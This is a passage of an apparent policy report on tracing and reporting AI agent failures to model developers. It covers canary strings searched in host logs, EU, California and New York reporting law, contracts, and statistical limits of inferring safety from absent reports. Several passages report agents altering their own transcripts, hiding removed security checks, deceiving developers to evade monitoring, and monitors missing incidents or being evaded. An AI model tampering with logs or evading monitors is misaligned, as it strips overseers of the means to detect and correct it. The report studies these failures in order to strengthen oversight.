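The agent may be able to interfere with the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small-scale alterations to about 7% of the transcripts they examined from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both accounts support having a system outside the agent's reach write the log. A tool provider's record is therefore valuable, because it contains the command that arrived, whatever the agent's transcript contains.

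Hashes could also reduce the conflict between privacy and evidence. A developer could delete a prompt after 30 days but keep its hash. If the product company later supplied its own copy, the developer could hash that copy and confirm that the text was unaltered. The product company would need to preserve the prompt exactly, because one extra space would change the hash. An outsider who obtained the hash of a short prompt could try to identify the prompt by testing guesses. To make this harder, the developer should include a random value in each hash calculation and either store that value with the hash or leave it with the customer. Customers with zero data retention would probably have to agree to the developer keeping hashes, since even a hash is a record of their activity.

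### Searching a host's logs for a planted string

All these methods require someone to attach an identifier before the failure. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent that carries none. It relies on the fact that text from the outside world enters the agent's prompt, and therefore the log of whichever company hosts the model. For an operator who isn't trying to hide, the protocol has four steps:

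1. An authorised party, acting for whoever the agent is harming, places a distinctive string where the agent will read it. The paper calls this string a canary.
2. The authorised party notes when the agent read it, and sends the string and a short time window to each participating model host.
3. Each host searches the inputs of the sessions that were active in that window.
4. The host reviews any match. It can warn the account holder, slow or suspend the account, or return the result for an investigation.

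If the agent accepts messages, the authorised party can send it the string. Otherwise the party has to predict where the agent will go next and put the string there. This is easy if the agent keeps returning to the same page and much harder if it visits only once.

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that checks a competing shop's prices. A fault makes the agent request the same pages thousands of times an hour, which slows the shop's website. The shop can see the traffic but not who owns the agent. An authorised party asks the shop to add a product code, "KX7-40291-QVD", to the pages it serves to that traffic. The agent reads one of these pages at 14:03, and the authorised party asks the model hosts to search their logs from 14:02 to 14:04 for the code.

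One host had 20,000 sessions active at 14:02, and 5,000 more began each minute, so it searched 30,000 sessions (20,000 + 2 × 5,000). It found the code in one of them, identified the retailer's account and told the retailer about the fault. If the shop had known only that the agent visited between two and three o'clock, the host would have had to search 320,000 sessions (20,000 + 60 × 5,000). The window must also allow for clocks that disagree and delays before the request reaches the model.

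### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they had placed in simulated conversations and every random identifier they had planted in web servers' responses to a test agent. This is unsurprising, because a computer can reliably find an exact string in a log. It is less certain that the string will reach the log at all.

Many agents process a page before the model reads it. Almost all of the best-performing visible strings survived ordinary programs that extract text from web pages. Some disappeared when a language model did the extraction, but each of the eight strings whose results the paper shows still got through more than 60% of the time. The researchers tested 30 strings, so the others presumably did worse.

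Where a string is placed also affects whether it reaches the model. In another test, the researchers added a filter that removed anything resembling tracking data, as a privacy-conscious operator might. Strings in filenames reached the model 90% of the time and visible reference numbers 87%, compared with 24% for strings in a page's hidden description tags. Each figure comes from only 32 to 45 observations, but the difference is large enough to favour putting strings in content that the agent needs for its task.

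A voice agent may mishear a code, and other agents may summarise a page before passing it on. For these cases, the researchers tested combinations of broader features, such as a speaker's mood or habits of phrasing. A host that looked for any three of five planted features found 96.4% of the marked conversations but also wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones, which would be about 450 of the 30,000 sessions in the shop's example. Requiring six of nine features cut false matches to 0.2%, or about 60 sessions, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. A distinctive string works much better than these combinations when it survives transcription or summarising.

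The time needed to search for a string rose in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the text as tokens, the units a model processes, was about twice as fast as searching it character by character. The tests covered 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, far fewer than a large host might have to search. Hosts can divide the work among many machines, so larger searches seem practical, but the paper did not test one on a host's production logs.

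### When the search would fail

The host must still have its logs when someone asks for the search, so zero data retention would normally prevent it. In principle, a host that knew the string in advance could check incoming requests for it and store only the match.

The search also requires that an outside company host the model for the agent's operator. If the retailer ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no outside company would have the prompt. If every host takes part, the victim does not need to know which one to ask, because the request goes to all of them. If only a few take part, a search that finds nothing could mean that the agent used a host outside the group, that the string never reached the model, or that the log no longer existed.

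A successful match identifies an account, which may not belong to the person who set the task. If the retailer had used a commercial agent, the account would belong to the product company, which would need to search its own logs for the same string. The company hosting the model may also not be its developer, so AWS could resolve a complaint about a Claude model on Bedrock without Anthropic learning of it.

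Canaries don't always have to be planted, because Chocron and colleagues also count any sufficiently long piece of the agent's input that is unique within the window. If the shop's missing table had an unusual name, such as "loyalty_points_2019_migrated", the product company or the model developer could search for that name in logs from around the time the table disappeared and find the run, even long after the agent finished. A common name such as "users" wouldn't work, because it would appear in many other runs.

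### Privacy and surveillance

An ID that stayed the same everywhere would let services track the person behind an agent. If the shop's engineer used one agent to manage databases, book medical appointments and read political news, the ID would connect all three activities. The companies could avoid this by creating a new random ID for each session and letting only the product company link it to a customer. The database host could still quote the ID in a complaint, but could not use it to recognise the engineer the next day.

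This protects people from the services their agents use, but less from the product company and the model developer. Those companies may already have the prompts, and a full trace would also show them what happened at each service, which could reveal competitors' activities and users' habits. Chan and colleagues accept that such measures raise concerns about privacy and concentrated power, and call for more study rather than immediate adoption. They also argue that societies routinely monitor people who act for others, as when employers monitor staff and shareholders monitor managers. The comparison is stronger for an agent that moves a company's money than for one that helps somebody look up an illness.

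Log searches don't require a permanent ID, and most operators never have to disclose anything. Chocron and colleagues point out that the host runs the search, so the authorised party sees no unrelated conversations. They want hosts to accept requests only from authorised parties, record those requests for auditors, and review each match before acting on it.

These protections are sensible, but the search could still be a powerful surveillance tool. A government could submit a sentence from a banned article and ask which accounts had given it to a model. Accepting only random strings created for a particular investigation would prevent that request, but the government could plant such a string on an opposition website and identify the owners of the agents that read it. The host could not tell from the string alone that the request was abusive. It would need to know where the authorised party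 had planted the string, what harm the agent had caused there, and whether people uninvolved in the harm were likely to read the same page.

For ordinary failures, the companies rarely need to identify anyone to a government. The shop wants its database table restored, and the product company and the model developer want to know why the agent deleted it. A random session ID that each company stores for a limited time would be enough to connect their records, and the shop could decide whether to share the ID when it complains.

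## Legal and contractual duties to pass information to the developer

The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York do not require the shop or the product company to tell the model developer about the deleted table. They require other reports, which go from the developer to the product company, from users to the product company, or from one of the three to a public authority.

The EU's AI Act sets duties to pass information in the most directions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current wording. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. In the shop's case, the model developer is the provider of a model, the product company is the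 provider of a system built on it, and the shop is the deployer.

Many of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that filter job applications, assess people's credit or help run the electricity supply safely. A coding agent that tidies a shop's database is not listed as high-risk.

| From | To | What they must pass on | Which AI | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Product company | Documentation about the model | General-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source ones | August 2025 |
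| Model developer and other suppliers | Product company | Information and technical access set out in a written agreement | High-risk systems | December 2027 |
| User at work | Product company and authorities | Serious incidents | High-risk systems | December 2027 |
| Product company | Authorities | Serious incidents | High-risk systems | December 2027 |
| Model developer | The EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | August 2025 |
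| User or product company | Model developer | No general duty | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In practice, this also delays the duty to report serious incidents. The Omnibus did not move the article that sets out this duty, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until the new dates.

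### What the developer must tell the product company

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give product companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The Act lists the minimum this information must cover, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy, how it interacts with other software, the maximum size of its inputs, and the data used to train it.

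The list does not include error rates, past incidents or known faults. If the developer knew that its model often mistakes idle tables for unused ones, the general requirement to explain limitations might oblige it to warn product companies. If it didn't know, the documentation would not mention the problem. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

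The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* describes how a product company can complain to the Commission if it thinks a developer has broken these rules. This could help a company that never received the documentation. The complaint has to allege that the developer broke the Act, so a company can't use the channel simply to report that a model deleted the wrong table.

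For high-risk systems, the product company and anyone who supplies it with a model, tool or other component will also have to agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will provide. A product company could use this agreement to get the model's raw reasoning, which it can't normally get, after a serious failure. But the agreement is meant to help the product company comply with the Act. It may include a promise to report faults to the model developer, but the Act does not require one.

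### A high-risk failure in recruitment

Suppose an employer uses an agent to sort job applications, and the agent rejects women whose CVs show a gap for maternity leave. This is a high-risk use. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so this failure would probably qualify. Under the rules due in December 2027, the reports would travel as follows:

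1. The employer immediately tells the product company, and then the national authority.
2. The product company reports to the authority as soon as it finds a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives an outer limit of 15 days after the product company or the employer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
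3. The product company investigates and corrects the fault. It must tell the authority before it alters the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause.
4. The authority immediately notifies the European Commission.

None of these steps involves the model developer, even though the rejections may have come from its model. The product company might ask the developer for help, and the authority might need information about the model. If the authority can't get that information, it can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The developer could therefore first hear of the incident when an official asks about it.

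The European Commission would be better placed than any company to notice that the same model had caused similar incidents in several products. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. But the developer could act on a pattern only if the product companies' reports named the model and the Commission told the developer.

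As part of ordinary monitoring, the provider of a high-risk system must also collect and analyse data about the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. The Act does not require the provider to share the results with the model developer.

The rules on logs also leave a gap, because the minimum retention period does not appear to cover the model developer's own API logs. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and both the product company and the deployer must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months, but the model developer is neither the system's provider nor its deployer. If the employer discovered the problem after three months, the product company should still have its log, but the developer could have deleted the only readable copy of the model's reasoning two months earlier.

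Reporting is simpler when one company develops both the model and the system. Its high-risk incidents generally go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office also receives incident reports about the most capable models, so the same officials should get both kinds of report.

### The developer's duty to track incidents

Developers of models with systemic risk must already "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty applies whether or not the system involved is high-risk, so a coding agent's failure can count as a serious incident if it does enough harm.

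The deletion that left the shop without loyalty points for a few days probably isn't a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. If the same mistake wiped a clinic's appointments and a patient missed urgent treatment, the developer might have to report it. But the clinic and the product company would have no matching duty to tell the developer, because the coding agent still wouldn't be a high-risk system.

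The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses this gap from the developer's side. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the relevant commitment, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers should monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give product companies, users and others clear channels for reporting incidents.

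A developer's report to the authorities should include a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and an analysis of the root cause. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates are due every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. The later deadlines are useful because the developer may need weeks to persuade another company to share its settings or tool code. If that company refuses, the developer may have to submit an analysis based mainly on its own log.

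According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce their duties. It can therefore check whether a developer has opened a reporting channel. The Code does not bind the shop or the product company, so neither has to use the channel.

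### Data protection law

The GDPR is the EU law most likely to apply to the shop's table. Its definition of a personal data breach includes the accidental loss or destruction of personal data, and a list of customers' loyalty points is personal data. The shop would have to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the shop had a good backup, it probably wouldn't need to notify the authority.

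Under the GDPR, a company that processes the data for the shop must report a breach to the shop without undue delay, so if the product company noticed the deletion first, it would have to tell the shop. The GDPR imposes no similar duty to tell a supplier whose product may have caused the loss, so again nobody would have to tell the model developer.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

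The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law uses "catastrophic" for risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
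- A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The shop's deletion meets none of these definitions. Even the intrusion into Hugging Face caused no reported injuries or losses on that scale, so only the fourth could plausibly cover it.

SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. It also requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact it. The shop could use this contact to complain about its table, but the law does not require the developer to investigate or reply.

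Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline would make no difference to the shop, because New York defines an incident similarly and also places the duty on the developer.

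Neither law requires product companies to give developers the information needed to recognise an incident. This matters more when an agent run by another company causes harm than when a model is stolen, because the developer should be able to detect a theft itself.

### What contracts require

A contract could impose a duty that these laws don't, but the developers' standard terms generally don't impose it either. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service and OpenAI's Services Agreement let each company use any feedback customers choose to give, but don't require customers to report a model's mistakes. Large customers can negotiate their own terms, which are rarely public.

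Both sets of terms also treat a customer's content as confidential. If the developer found the DROP TABLE statement in its own log, it would normally need the product company's permission to send the log to the database host and ask what had happened.

The product company has similar obligations to the shop. Companies that sell agents commonly name model developers among the subcontractors that process customers' data, as Cursor does with Anthropic and OpenAI. Naming them allows the product company to send prompts to the model but may not cover sending the developer other material to diagnose a fault. The shop's settings page, for example, was never part of a prompt and may contain passwords.

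The shop and the product company could agree in advance that the product company may share the affected session and relevant settings, with passwords removed, with the model developer after a failure. Without such a clause, an engineer would have to ask the shop for permission to report the fault, and might decide that one deleted table wasn't worth the trouble.

### The case for a duty to report upstream

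The main argument for a legal duty is that when a product company fixes a failure, it protects only its own customers, while the developer can often correct the model for everyone. Under EU law, developers of the most capable models are also expected to track serious incidents, which they can't do reliably if the companies that see those incidents don't have to report them.

Reed and colleagues argue that regulation should cover the whole supply chain and allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. They are mainly concerned that information about risks isn't passed down the chain to users, probably because of commercial confidentiality. The same reasoning supports a duty to pass information up the chain to the developer, since the shop and the product company know about harm that the developer can't observe.

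Medicine offers a precedent: when a medical device may have caused a serious injury, a US hospital must report it to the device's manufacturer within 10 working days. The comparison is imperfect because a hospital usually knows which device it used, while the shop may not know which model its agent ran on. The product company does know, so the duty would suit it better than the shop.

The simplest objection to a reporting duty is its cost, since a small product company may not have staff to investigate every failure. But the duty could require the company to send only the request ID, the model's name, the time and two sentences about the harm. The developer could look up the rest. If the company had saved the request ID, the report would take a few minutes.

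Privacy is a harder problem. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) describe how the logs needed to hold someone accountable can themselves become a form of surveillance. A medical agent's audit trail, for example, may contain intimate details about patients. They suggest disclosing only selected parts of a record and setting different retention rules for routine data and evidence needed for an investigation.

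A request ID fits this approach well because it lets the developer find a log it already has without receiving new personal data. But if the customer has zero data retention, the developer may have no log to find. The product company would then have to send part of the conversation, so the duty would be most intrusive for the customers who had done the most to keep their data private.

Fear of liability could make companies less honest in required reports, as it may already discourage voluntary ones. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A similar rule for reports to developers would help, though a court might still consider the facts in them. Developers also have a reason to be wary of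 these reports, because a developer that has been warned can't plausibly claim ignorance if its model repeats the mistake.

A duty that starts only when a company becomes aware of a failure could also reward companies that avoid looking for failures. It would be safer for the duty to start when a user reports serious harm, before anyone has established the cause.

A broad reporting duty could overwhelm developers with trivial reports. If 2,000 product companies each sent one developer 10 reports a week, and each report took 15 minutes to read, the developer would need 125 full-time staff just to read them (20,000 × 0.25 hours ÷ 40 hours). If the duty covered only serious harm, and one report in 500 involved it, the developer would receive 40 reports a week, which would take 10 hours to read.

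The objections are therefore better arguments for a narrow duty than for no duty. Product companies could report each case of serious harm by a short deadline, without having to prove that the model was at fault. For lesser failures, they could send the developer quarterly counts, sorted by model and type of mistake. The shop's deletion would then be counted under "deleted data that was still in use", and the developer could ask for the request ID if that number began to rise.

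## What a developer can infer from few or no reports

If nobody tells the model developer when its model deletes the wrong table, the developer may conclude that this rarely happens. It could then use that conclusion in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists data from real-world operation as one of seven families of evidence for such arguments. But months without reports are good evidence only if the developer would probably have heard about any failures.

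### A quiet record as evidence of safety

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* uses this kind of evidence to assess whether Claude Opus 4.6 might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argues that people had used its earlier models so widely, including for high-stakes work, that it would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had consistently pursued dangerous goals. It had seen none, and it considered Opus 4.6 similar to its predecessor in training and capabilities. The report also relies on other evidence, such as pre-release tests.

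Anthropic acknowledges that the argument depends on having had a good view of how people used the earlier models. It had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers and relied on voluntary reports from users and researchers. It expected to hear about "a significant fraction of highly-consequential incidents" from the people they affected. But it had made only a modest effort to check how reliably people report a model's bad behaviour, and it wasn't confident of hearing about every important kind of problem even from its own staff.

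Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, gave the scarcity of reports less weight because the new model was much more capable than the last. Both documents also acknowledge that a misaligned model could avoid detection for many months after release, in which case its good behaviour would prove little. Anthropic considered this very unlikely for its models up to Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see less successful attempts first.

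In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the company would notice a serious problem, because it discovered its models' break-ins during tests only when OpenAI's incident prompted a review. This objection is strong because Anthropic had complete transcripts of those tests, far better evidence than it has about most customers' agents.

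### What zero reports can rule out

Suppose customers run N sessions, a particular failure happens in a fraction r of them, and each failure has a chance p of producing a usable report, meaning one that reaches the developer with enough detail to identify the behaviour. The developer should then expect N × r × p usable reports. If failures are rare and independent of one another, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, a standard description of how counts of rare events vary. The chance of receiving none is:

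P(no reports) = e^(−N × r × p)

The chance of receiving no reports falls to 5% when N × r × p is about 3. So if no reports arrive, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate r is about 3 ÷ (N × p).

The value of p depends on several steps, and many reports are lost at these steps. The shares in the table below are invented but plausible, and each applies only to the failures that got through the previous step.

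| Step | Share that gets through | Remaining from 10,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the failure | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| They attribute it to the agent | 0.4 | 2,000 |
| They report it | 0.1 | 200 |
| The product company passes the report on | 0.2 | 40 |
| The report has enough detail | 0.5 | 20 |

Multiplying the shares gives a p of 0.002. If customers ran 10 million sessions and the developer received no usable reports, the upper bound on r would be 3 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.002), or 0.00015. At that rate, the sessions would include about 1,500 failures. If every failure produced a usable report and the developer still received none, the upper bound would be only about 3 failures per 10 million sessions.

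The 1,500 is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true number could be zero. If it were higher than 1,500, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of receiving no reports. Multiplying N by p gives 20,000, so ten million sessions without a report provide only as much evidence as 20,000 sessions that somebody checked thoroughly and found free of the failure.

With the same p, one usable report would suggest about 500 failures, and the upper bound would rise to about 2,400.

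These results are very sensitive to p, which developers seldom know. If each of the five shares were half its assumed value, p would be 32 times smaller and the bound would rise from 1,500 failures to 48,000. If each were twice its assumed value, the bound would fall to about 47. Errors in different shares would probably partly cancel out, but a developer that has only guessed at the shares can't justify a precise bound.

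### Which sessions count

N, the number of sessions, can be misleading too. Anthropic can't reliably group API requests into sessions, so it would have to estimate N for other companies' agents. It would also need to exclude sessions in which the failure could not have happened. If only 1% of the 10 million sessions gave the agent a way to delete a database, the relevant N is 100,000. The bound still allows 1,500 failures, which is 0.015% of all sessions but 1.5% of those in which a deletion was possible.

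Combining sessions from different versions of a model is also risky. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents the argument that evaluation results for one version offer no guarantee about the next unless the developer controls changes and repeats its tests. The same reasoning applies to deployment records. If the 10 million sessions were split equally among five versions, the bound for each version would be five times higher, at 0.00075.

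An average p can also hide differences between product companies. If each company passes on a fifth of its complaints, reports of a widespread failure should eventually reach the developer. The average is the same if a fifth of the companies pass on every complaint and the rest pass on none. But then the developer will never receive a report of a failure that happens only in the product of a company that passes on none, however many sessions that company's customers run.

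### Severe, subtle and concealed failures

The value of p differs between kinds of failure, so the next table applies the same calculation to three invented examples, again with 10 million sessions and no reports. In the first, a business loses its live database. In the second, the shop rounds loyalty points incorrectly. In the third, an agent removes a security check and tells the user that the check is still there.

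| | Lost database | Missing points | Concealed removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Attributed to the agent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reported | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Passed on | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Detailed enough | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| p | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| Upper bound on failures | 30 | 150,000 | 30,000 |

Anyone who discovered the concealed removal would probably take it seriously, so most of its shares are high. But almost nobody discovers it, and if nobody did, p would be zero and there would be no upper bound.

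The mix of reports can be just as misleading. If the developer received ten reports of lost databases and two of missing points, it might give priority to the databases because they seemed five times as common. Dividing each count by p for that kind of failure suggests about 100 lost databases and 100,000 cases of missing points. The databases may still deserve priority because each loss does more harm.

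Anthropic expected to hear about severe incidents, which implies that p is high for such incidents. The PocketOS deletion, which millions of people read about, supports this. But the first two organisations that Anthropic reached after its own test incidents had noticed nothing, so even for severe failures, the share that someone notices can be well below 1.

When a safety case cites a lack of failure reports, the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how likely each failure is to be reported. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its model never deletes live databases and that it deletes one per 100,000 sessions. At the higher rate, 10 million sessions would include about 100 deletions. If each deletion had a 10% chance of being reported to the developer, it would expect ten reports, and the chance of receiving none would be about 1 in 22,000, so receiving none would practically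 rule that rate out. If each deletion had only a 0.2% chance of being reported, the developer would have an 82% chance of receiving no reports even at the higher rate, so receiving none should reduce its belief in that rate only from 50% to about 45%.

Anthropic also argues that a model that attempted sabotage would probably do so more than once, giving monitors several chances to catch it. If the chance of an attack were the same and independent at each of many opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack could not be much above 37%. The argument is good where monitoring is reliable. A monitor that independently catches each attempt 80% of the time has a 96% chance of catching at least one of two. But if p, the chance that an attempt produces a usable report, is 0.002, even 100 attempts have only about an 18% chance of producing one.

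### Estimating the total from two sources

Developers can sometimes estimate how many failures they have missed by comparing two sources. This method is called capture-recapture, after the way biologists estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones they catch the next time.

Suppose user reports identify 40 failures, a scan of the developer's logs identifies 60, and six appear in both. The scan found six of the 40 failures that users reported, or 15%. If it found the same share of all failures, then its 60 are 15% of the total:

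estimated total = 40 × 60 ÷ 6 = 400

The two sources together contain 94 different failures, so the developer would have missed about 306. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. Four matches would give a total of 600, and eight would give 300. The formula gives no answer when there are no matches, so a developer that has received no reports can't use it. A developer also needs to recognise when a report and a log entry describe the same failure, which is much easier if the report includes a request ID.

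The method assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a failure found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other, but this is often false. Imagine 1,000 failures, of which 100 produce an obvious error message and 900 leave no sign that users or the scan would recognise. Users report 40 of the obvious ones and the scan finds 50, with 20 in both. The formula gives a total of 100 (40 × 50 ÷ 20), which misses the other 900. A developer would similarly underestimate the total if it designed its scan to look for failures like the ones users had already reported.

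Dependence can also make the estimate too high. An agent might fail 400 times, half of them at customers whose logs the developer keeps and half at banks with zero data retention. The banks report 30 of their failures because they check the agent's work carefully, and the other customers report ten. The scan finds 60 failures, all at customers with logs, and only three match a user report. The formula gives 800 (40 × 60 ÷ 3), twice the true number.

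A developer can reduce these errors by making separate estimates for different kinds of customer and failure. It can also add a third source, such as an independent audit, to check whether the first two tend to find the same cases. Neither step would reveal a failure that every source misses.

Anthropic's first searches of its own test transcripts found four incidents, and a much wider search later found the same four. If the searches were independent, the estimated total would be four (4 × 4 ÷ 4), with none left to find. But both relied on AI to review transcripts. New monitors that read a model's chain of thought missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated. Equally convincing reasoning in another transcript could cause both searches to miss an incident, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that none remain.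 The searches also covered only tests and other internal runs, so they don't measure how many failures customers had.

### Side effects of medicines

Researchers have measured under-reporting far more thoroughly for medicines than for AI agents. Doctors and patients can voluntarily report suspected side effects, and researchers can compare the number of reports with the number of side effects that hospitals or general practices find when they monitor patients closely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that found under-reporting as high as 94%. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that people report only 5–10% of side effects, but notes that the true extent is unknown and may differ between drugs.

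Severe reactions don't always reach the authorities either. A Canadian study found 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, but the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. Reporting was much better in two Australian groups, at 71.6% for severe skin reactions and 47.5% for anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction. These groups had about 80 patients each, and the skin reactions all came from one centre, so the shares may not be typical. Still, the range is a good reason not to assume that p is high just because a failure is serious.

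If 6% of agent failures produced usable reports, a developer that received no reports from 10 million sessions could infer that there were at most about 50 failures, compared with 1,500 in the invented case. The reporting rate could easily be lower for agents than for medicines, because doctors are trained to recognise side effects and can report them straight to a national authority, while the shop's complaint reaches the developer only if the product company passes it on. A drug's composition can also stay the same for decades, unlike the model behind an agent.

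Model developers have one advantage over drug companies, which have no recording of what their product did inside each patient. A model developer may have a complete log of the agent's run, which it can search for failures that nobody reported.

### Crashes involving driver assistance

US crash-reporting rules for driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises, show how access to data affects the number of reports. Since 2021 the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. These include any that cause a death, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag.

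NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covers 392 crashes reported by 15 May 2022. The Drive reports that 273 of them involved Teslas. This doesn't establish that Tesla's system was more dangerous, because NHTSA didn't adjust the counts for the number of cars or the distance they travelled. NHTSA also warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

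Suppose two carmakers' systems are each involved in 1,000 crashes. One carmaker receives data from its cars and learns of 900, while the other relies on customer complaints and learns of 100. The first carmaker's system would look nine times as dangerous. Similarly, a model developer that runs its own coding agent and reads feedback carefully could report more failures than a competitor that sells mainly through cloud platforms, even if the first developer's model is safer.

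A manufacturer that knows about a crash may still know little about the outcome. The reports gave the severity of injuries for only 98 of the 392 crashes. A car's data can show that an airbag opened without showing whether anyone was hurt. Similarly, a model developer's log can show a deletion without showing that someone lost loyalty points because of it.

A developer can also be slow to learn of a death, as Ford was with BlueCruise, its driver-assistance system. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, reports that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed that collection to send crash data. The NTSB (2026), which investigated both crashes, listed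 manufacturers' inadequate awareness of such crashes as a safety issue.

Under NHTSA's order, a manufacturer's duty to report begins only when it receives notice of a crash. Consumer Reports argues that this lets companies avoid reporting by not collecting the data, and wants the duty to cover any manufacturer that has the technical means to monitor its cars. Such a rule would be harder to apply to model developers, because monitoring every customer's agent would mean reading material much more private than an airbag signal.

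The delays also affect N. If reports usually take a month to arrive, a developer shouldn't count last week's sessions as report-free, because users haven't had time to complain.

Crashes are easier to count than agent failures. Police and insurers keep their own records of many crashes, which researchers can compare with manufacturers' reports, but nobody outside the shop and its suppliers would have a record of its missing table. A crash also happens at a definite moment, so a 30-second rule makes sense, whereas the effects of an agent's mistake may appear hours or weeks later.

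### Planting known failures

A developer can measure parts of p by planting known failures and counting how many it hears about. Anthropic has tested part of its internal monitoring this way. It took five transcripts from an exercise in which staff staged dangerous behaviour, added them to a day's traffic and checked whether the later stage of its system would bring them to a researcher's attention. The system did so for four, but with only five attempts, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

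Results for one kind of failure may not apply to another. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs at Anthropic. The first stage of the monitoring flagged both incidents, but the later stage didn't alert a researcher to either, probably because it focused on more dangerous behaviour. These accidents resemble the shop's deletion much more closely than the staged transcripts do.

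Deliberate evasion can reduce the share further. A METR researcher who tested the same monitoring found one evasion strategy that it almost never caught. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) considers monitoring the strongest evidence when developers regularly test whether it can be evaded.

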